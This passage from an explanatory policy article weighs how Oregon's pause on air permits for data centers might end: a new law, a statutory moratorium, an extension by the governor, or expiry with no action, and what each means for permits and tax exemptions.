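| A law passes in June | July 2027, possibly after revisions |
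| The pause expires with no new law | July 2027 |
| The governor extends the pause to the end of 2027 | January 2028 |
| A three-year moratorium follows the pause | July 2030 |

#### A new law in time

A law with an emergency clause could replace the pause by spring. The company would gain about 100 days compared with waiting until July and would know the new conditions before spending more money.

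Lawmakers would have to decide whether new requirements apply to applications that DEQ has already received. If so, a company that designed its campus around diesel generators might have to redesign it and repeat part of the air review. Otherwise, the applications held since October could go ahead under the old rules, and the pause would have delayed those projects without improving them.

A law passed in the last week of June would leave agencies only days to write detailed rules before DEQ resumed its work. The Legislature could solve this by holding certain permits until the rules are ready, with a fixed deadline to limit the wait.

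#### A moratorium by statute

The Legislature could also turn the pause into a statutory moratorium, which would largely settle the dispute over the governor's authority. The statute could add provisions that Kotek's letter apparently lacks, such as a minimum size and exemptions for hospitals and factories.

In August, four Democratic lawmakers and two candidates proposed a three-year moratorium, according to News Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026). Baumhardt reported that lawmakers in 15 other states had proposed pauses within the previous year. About 100 demonstrators asked for a three-year pause at the September rally outside the Capitol, but Kotek did not endorse a pause as long or as broad as they wanted, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026).

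Tammy Carpenter, a newly elected Democratic representative from Washington County, campaigned on a three-year pause and argues that Oregon needs the time to work out how to manage the industry. But the Focal found little support for it in the Legislature. Even some skeptics of data centers worry privately that companies would move to states where they can use coal and gas. That could leave the climate worse off, and Oregon would have no say over the projects.

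A moratorium would need only a simple majority if it contained no tax provisions. It would also need an emergency clause, because without one it could not begin until about late September, and DEQ would have nearly three months to issue permits after the pause ended. Companies with finished drafts would have a strong reason to press for a decision during that time. The bill would also have to state whether DEQ should keep working on pending applications or return them, since an air quality analysis from 2026 may be out of date by 2030.

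#### Another letter

If the session ended without a law, the governor could write to DEQ again and choose a later date. She could do this in one day, without a vote. An extension to the end of 2027 would bring the total length of the pause to almost 15 months.

Extending the pause would be harder to defend than the first letter. By July, the committee's report and the 2027 session, Kotek's two reasons for waiting, would both be in the past. A company whose draft had been ready since October 2026 would have a better claim that DEQ was taking unreasonably long. An extension would also keep the lawsuit by the City of Umatilla and Umatilla County going. A short extension would be easier to justify if it let agencies finish rules under a law that had already passed.

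#### Expiry with nothing in place

If nobody acts, DEQ will resume permit work on 1 July 2027 under the rules it had in October 2026. It will start processing finished draft permits again, with Amazon's Boardman application among the first. Residents could again press for a hearing, but DEQ would have no new grounds for refusing the permit.

Once House Bill 4084's exclusion ends in late September, new data centers could again apply for standard enterprise zone exemptions. A company that waited through the pause could receive its air permit in the summer and seek a full property tax exemption in the fall. Lawmakers who want to prevent that have to pass a tax bill in the 2027 session.
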